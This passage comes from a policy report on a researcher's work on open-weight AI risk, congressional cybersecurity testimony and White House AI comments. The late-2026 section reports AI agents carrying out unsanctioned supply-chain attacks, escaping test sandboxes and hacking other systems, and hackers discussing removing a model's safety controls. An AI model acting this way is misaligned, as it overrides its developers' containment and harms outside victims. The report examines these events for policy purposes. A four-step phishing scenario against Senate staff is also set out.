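Under voluntary standards, one company's caution also achieves little if another releases a similarly dangerous model. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic with DeepSeek. Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 model carried a potentially high risk of assisting with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published, with few constraints, a model that scored higher on general benchmarks, though Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure the same danger. They would allow more openness only as developers demonstrate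 safety. Some models would be available only to vetted researchers, and the most dangerous might never be released.

Wong's premise is stronger for AI agents than for published model weights. A company that deploys a bad phishing agent suffers much of the damage itself and can switch the agent off. The harm from dangerous weights falls mainly on strangers. The agents study treats rollback as a basic precaution, but developers cannot roll back weights they have published.

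Wong's concern for small developers is a good reason to keep any binding rule narrow. De Gregorio suggests controlling specific abilities, such as consistently producing working attacks on critical vulnerabilities, instead of restricting whole models. Such a rule would not affect the maths tutor, but it would still need reliable tests, which makes Wong's validation proposal more valuable.

Jurisdiction is a harder problem for supporters of limits, because an American law could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead. Unless other governments joined in, a limit would mostly gain time, which could still be worth having if defenders used it to fix vulnerabilities.

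### How the studies look in late 2026

Defenders now have less time before open-weight models catch up with the frontier in cyber ability. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind. It has since measured a narrower gap, reported as four months in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI warns that this doesn't show whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

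Those jumps have continued. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at offensive cyber work in all three sets of tests. In the tests on real software and hardware, success on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, though neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

If open-weight models reach the same level, the NTIA's 2024 finding of insufficient evidence will be a poor guide to whether anyone should publish them. Wong could not have used these results in April 2025, but her proposals set no threshold for replacing voluntary guidance with firmer measures.

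Her warning about China has held up better. According to R Street's *Model Panic*, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on 13 June 2026. It performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. A day earlier, the US Commerce Department had used binding powers to shut down access to two closed models from the American company Anthropic over cyber risks. They stayed offline for 18 days, while GLM 5.2 remained free to download. By July the government was reportedly considering restrictions on open models too, especially Chinese ones, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*.

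*Model Panic*, which has no named author, still favours voluntary guidelines and investment in validation. It argues that restricting access to one model doesn't stop people from getting similar abilities elsewhere, since two security firms got results comparable to those of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model by running older open models together. This is a fair objection to relying on restrictions, but it is also evidence that open models can already help attackers as well as defenders find weaknesses. The article also reports that hackers were discussing how to strip GLM 5.2 of its safety controls.

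The agents study's advice to use narrow permissions and incident reports remains sound, but the study concentrates on outsiders who attack an agent and only briefly mentions agents that drift from their purpose. In simulations that AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters account of a Bloomberg report.

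These escapes complicate the advice to start in a sandbox. Wong and Saade treat isolation as the safe first stage, but an agent that can break into a company network may also be able to escape a test. The sandbox therefore needs its own defences and monitoring before the first trial begins. AISI published a report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during one of its own cyber tests. In October 2026, it announced changes to the security of its evaluations and said more work remained.

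## Where has Wong addressed Congress, agencies, the press and live audiences?

Wong has co-written testimony for both chambers of Congress about the phones, passwords and private email accounts of people who work there. She wrote it with Daniel Schuman, executive director of the American Governance Institute, which works on how Congress runs itself, and Sean Vitka, executive director of Demand Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group. Each version has one sentence on AI. Wong's advice to the government on AI went mainly to the White House.

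### Testimony on staff members' devices

Schuman, Wong and Vitka addressed *Senate Appropriations Committee Testimony on Enhancing Cybersecurity Support for Senate Staff* to the subcommittee that funds the legislative branch. The testimony is undated, but it was online by 8 May 2025, while the subcommittee was holding hearings on the 2026 budget. They made almost the same case to the House in March 2026, in *Testimony Before the House Appropriations Subcommittee on the Legislative Branch, FY 2027*.

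They argue that an attacker who cannot break into Congress's own network can go after the people who use it. Staff are supposed to do official work on official systems, but they sometimes use personal phones and accounts, particularly when travelling. An attacker can also learn a staff member's contacts and routines from social media and stolen messages. Someone who gets into a private account can harass or coerce its owner.

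These dangers can build on one another. An attack on a Senate office might go like this:

1. An online shop leaks a legislative aide's password. The aide used the same password for a personal email account, so the attacker gets in.
2. The inbox contains a meeting schedule that the aide forwarded from work to read on the train.
3. The attacker writes to a colleague from the aide's real address, mentions Thursday's meeting, and links to a fake Senate sign-in page.
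4. The colleague enters an official password, and the attacker tries it on the Senate network.

Schuman and colleagues recommend ordinary remedies, including a password manager, which creates and stores a different password for each account. It would have stopped this attack at the first step. Senate staff already had one for official use, but many did not use one at home. They also recommend multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity and so makes a stolen password much less useful. The Senate version suggests either a free app that generates codes or a hardware key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps. The key is safer because a modern one works only with the genuine site, whereas an attacker can trick someone into typing a code into a fake page.

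They made three requests of each chamber:

- **Voluntary support.** Officials would offer advice, training and guidance on securing personal devices and accounts. In the Senate this would be the job of the Sergeant at Arms, who oversees its security and much of its technology. In the House, the Chief Administrative Officer would run the programme with the House Sergeant at Arms, and it would cover representatives as well as staff.
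- **Funded tools.** Congress would pay for free or heavily subsidised password managers, hardware keys or secure messaging. The Senate version suggests $500,000, and the House version gives no figure.
- **Legal authority.** The funding law would make clear that these officials may provide help with personal security, and that the help is not for campaign purposes.

The Senate figure of $500,000 looks reasonable. It would buy 10,000 hardware keys if each cost $50, though subscriptions recur every year and somebody has to run the training. The campaign restriction is harder to apply. A staff member who volunteers on a campaign may use the same phone for work and the campaign, and a password manager protects every account stored in it. Schuman and colleagues don't explain how officials would separate official use from campaign use.

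They also don't discuss what the officials securing a phone could see on it. Some staff may not want their employer to have access to their private messages, and the people who volunteer for help may already be the careful ones.

The testimony cites no case in which a hacked personal account led to a breach of Congress. Soon afterward, in June 2025, the cybersecurity news site Krebs on Security (2025) reported that FBI agents had briefed Capitol Hill staff on securing their phones. Someone had reportedly used a contacts list from the personal phone of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to impersonate her to lawmakers. Wiles did not work for Congress, but the incident shows how data from one person's private phone can help an attacker deceive others in government.

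The testimony mentions AI only as a technology that makes attacks more potent, and neither version gives an example. By March 2026 Wong had already published work on AI-written scam emails and imitated voices, and those examples would have made the point more concrete.

Wong submitted the House testimony in writing rather than in person. She signed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* on 11 March 2026, with a subject line that includes "Public Witness Testimony for the Record", and declared no related federal grants or foreign payments. At the hearing on 17 March, subcommittee chairman Valadao (2026) noted that public witnesses had filed fourteen testimonies (*Valadao Remarks at Legislative Branch Member Day Hearing*). The Senate version was probably also filed in writing, since the printed record of the 2025 hearings, the Senate Appropriations Committee's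 *Legislative Branch Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), does not list Wong, Schuman or Vitka as a witness.

### Did Congress act on the requests?

The Senate has acted on part of the problem, but there is no sign that it set up the programme Wong and her co-authors wanted. In its July 2025 report, *Legislative Branch Appropriations, 2026*, the Senate Appropriations Committee told the Sergeant at Arms to keep educating members and staff about personal cybersecurity, and to keep exploring voluntary help with personal devices for senators only. These instructions are weak evidence that the testimony had any effect, because Schuman and colleagues had already credited the committee with both when they asked it to go further.

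The final law, enacted in November 2025, did not add a device programme for Senate staff. Its explanatory statement, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C—Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2026*, keeps the July instructions in force. The new Senate administrative provisions it describes cover unspent office money and a delegation of authority.

Senate staff did get a related service. Hemingway (2026), in *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*, told senators that April that her office, the Sergeant at Arms, was using 2026 funds for digital privacy protection. The service is open to senators, their spouses, relatives who live with them, and Senate staff. It scans data brokers, people-search sites, search results and signs of breaches for personal information such as home addresses and phone numbers. This could make it harder to profile staff and write convincing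 phishing emails, but it does not replace a password manager or a hardware key. It is unclear whether Wong's testimony influenced the service.

Cost was probably not the main obstacle. Hemingway thanked the committee for $75 million to pay for senators' own security, or $750,000 each. That is more than Wong and her co-authors suggested for the entire Senate staff. The security money was mostly a response to physical danger. The Capitol Police investigated 14,938 concerning statements, behaviours and communications in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 9,474 threat cases the year before.

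Legal authority may be a bigger problem. Roll Call's *Senators want help securing the personal phones of members and staff* (2019) describes a bill from Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, that would have let the Sergeant at Arms help senators and some staff secure personal devices and accounts. In a letter to colleagues, Wyden (2025) was still seeking changes to the law so that the Sergeant at Arms could protect senators' phones and accounts. He was particularly worried about the campaign and personal phones that most senators use. If senators still lacked this protection, their staff were unlikely to get it soon.

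The House was still working on its 2027 funding bill in the summer of 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026), the House Appropriations Committee approved its version in May by 34 votes to 28. None of the 18 amendments it considered was about staff cybersecurity. The committee may still have addressed the issue in the report that accompanies the bill, where committees often put such instructions. A summary from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats lists a "Cybersecurity Program" within the Sergeant at Arms's $127 million, but it is unclear whether this covers personal devices. The Senate committee had not taken up its own bill by 30 July.

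### Comments to the White House on AI

Pugh and Wong signed their team's 15 March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan. The comments covered only cybersecurity, privacy and open-source AI because a colleague, Adam Thierer, had filed separately on broader AI policy. R Street also submitted comments that year on the national AI research and development plan.

Pugh and Wong asked for guidelines and tiered liability protection for open-source AI, both of which Wong's study would propose a month later. They rejected licensing and certification requirements. They also wanted CISA to issue voluntary security guidance that would help users tell likely threats from hype.

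Pugh and Wong's largest request was a federal privacy law that would set a single national standard and override the privacy laws that about 20 states already had. It would include data-security requirements, which existing federal rules impose only in certain sectors. They did not want any provisions specific to AI, and they recommended Texas as a better model than the European Union.

They also opposed rigid rules on data minimisation (collecting only the data an organisation needs) because AI needs "more and better data." But they warned in the same comments that China wants to steal Americans' data and could use AI to infer who might be an intelligence asset. Collecting less data is one of the surest defences against such theft, since nobody can steal records that a company never kept. Their preference for flexibility therefore carries a security risk, which they don't weigh.

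Their main answer to the conflict was technology that lets organisations learn from data while exposing less of it. The R Street Institute comments name three kinds:

- **Differential privacy** adds carefully measured random noise to results, so that they reveal little about any one person.
- **Federated learning**, which Wong's open-source study also covers, keeps raw data on users' devices.
- **Homomorphic encryption** allows a computer to perform calculations on data that remains encrypted.

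Pugh and Wong asked for grants, research funding and training to spread these methods. They also suggested protecting organisations that adopted them in good faith from some legal liability. This protection is better than the liability shield in Wong's open-source study, because a company would have to improve its privacy practices to qualify.

In the comments, Pugh and Wong also distinguished AI security from AI "safety" (their quotation marks). They wrote that safety concerns had often served to justify excessive caution, and they urged the United States to promote its own security standards abroad to counter restrictive foreign rules. They wanted policy to focus on threats backed by evidence, such as data breaches and attacks on AI models.

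The distinction between security and safety is hard to maintain for AI agents. When an agent escapes a test environment and hacks another company, as has since happened, the victim has a security problem because the developer's system did something it was not supposed to do, which is a safety problem. A policy that addressed only outside attackers would not address that cause.

### The National Cybersecurity Strategy

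In March 2026 the Trump administration released a National Cybersecurity Strategy with six "pillars". Wong welcomed it and drew three lessons in *Statement responding to the Trump administration's new National Cybersecurity Strategy*.

Her first point was that threats now extend well beyond traditional hacking and malware. Criminals and other attackers increasingly use overlapping methods, and some gain access to systems in advance to exploit it later. She supported using the federal government's powers to impose consequences on attackers, which she thought essential to deterring them.

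Her second point was that the government must prepare for new technology as well as current attacks. She singled out post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the security of AI systems.

Third, she praised the strategy's "pragmatic, risk-based approach" to regulation. She argued that more compliance requirements do not necessarily improve security, and that regulators should align their rules so defenders can focus on the most important threats. She also stressed the need for skilled staff.

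The statement contains no criticism. Wong supports aligning regulations but does not choose between a common baseline and rules for each sector, the issue that had divided the government and industry in her 2024 harmonisation study. She was responding quickly to breaking news, so the statement is a better guide to her general position than to the strategy's merits.

### Press and events

Wong's writing for outside publications includes a September 2024 article on American leadership in AI for Dark Reading, a cybersecurity news site, and a later essay on scams for American Affairs.

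Outside coverage of her work has come from the trade press. Mitchell (2025), in *R Street report examines open-source AI cyber risks, calls for federal guidelines*, covered her open-source study for Inside Cybersecurity, a subscription news service, on 24 April 2025. The article quotes the study and opens with its claim that open-source AI is "indispensable" to American leadership. Inside AI Policy has also covered her work. Both outlets serve readers who follow technology regulation, so the coverage is stronger evidence of her reach among policy specialists than among the public.

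The best-documented event is a reception for R Street's working group on AI and cybersecurity, held in the Dirksen Senate Office Building on 22 May 2024. The R Street Institute's *Cyber Resilience and Innovation in the Age of AI* lists Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, as keynote speaker and Wong, Chang and Pugh as the other speakers. The programme included a presentation of the group's findings "from the past nine months", which supports Wong's account of how long the group ran. The page is an invitation, so it does not record what she said.

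Rounds also sat on the Senate subcommittee that Wong and her co-authors addressed in 2025. It is unclear whether he took any interest in their requests.
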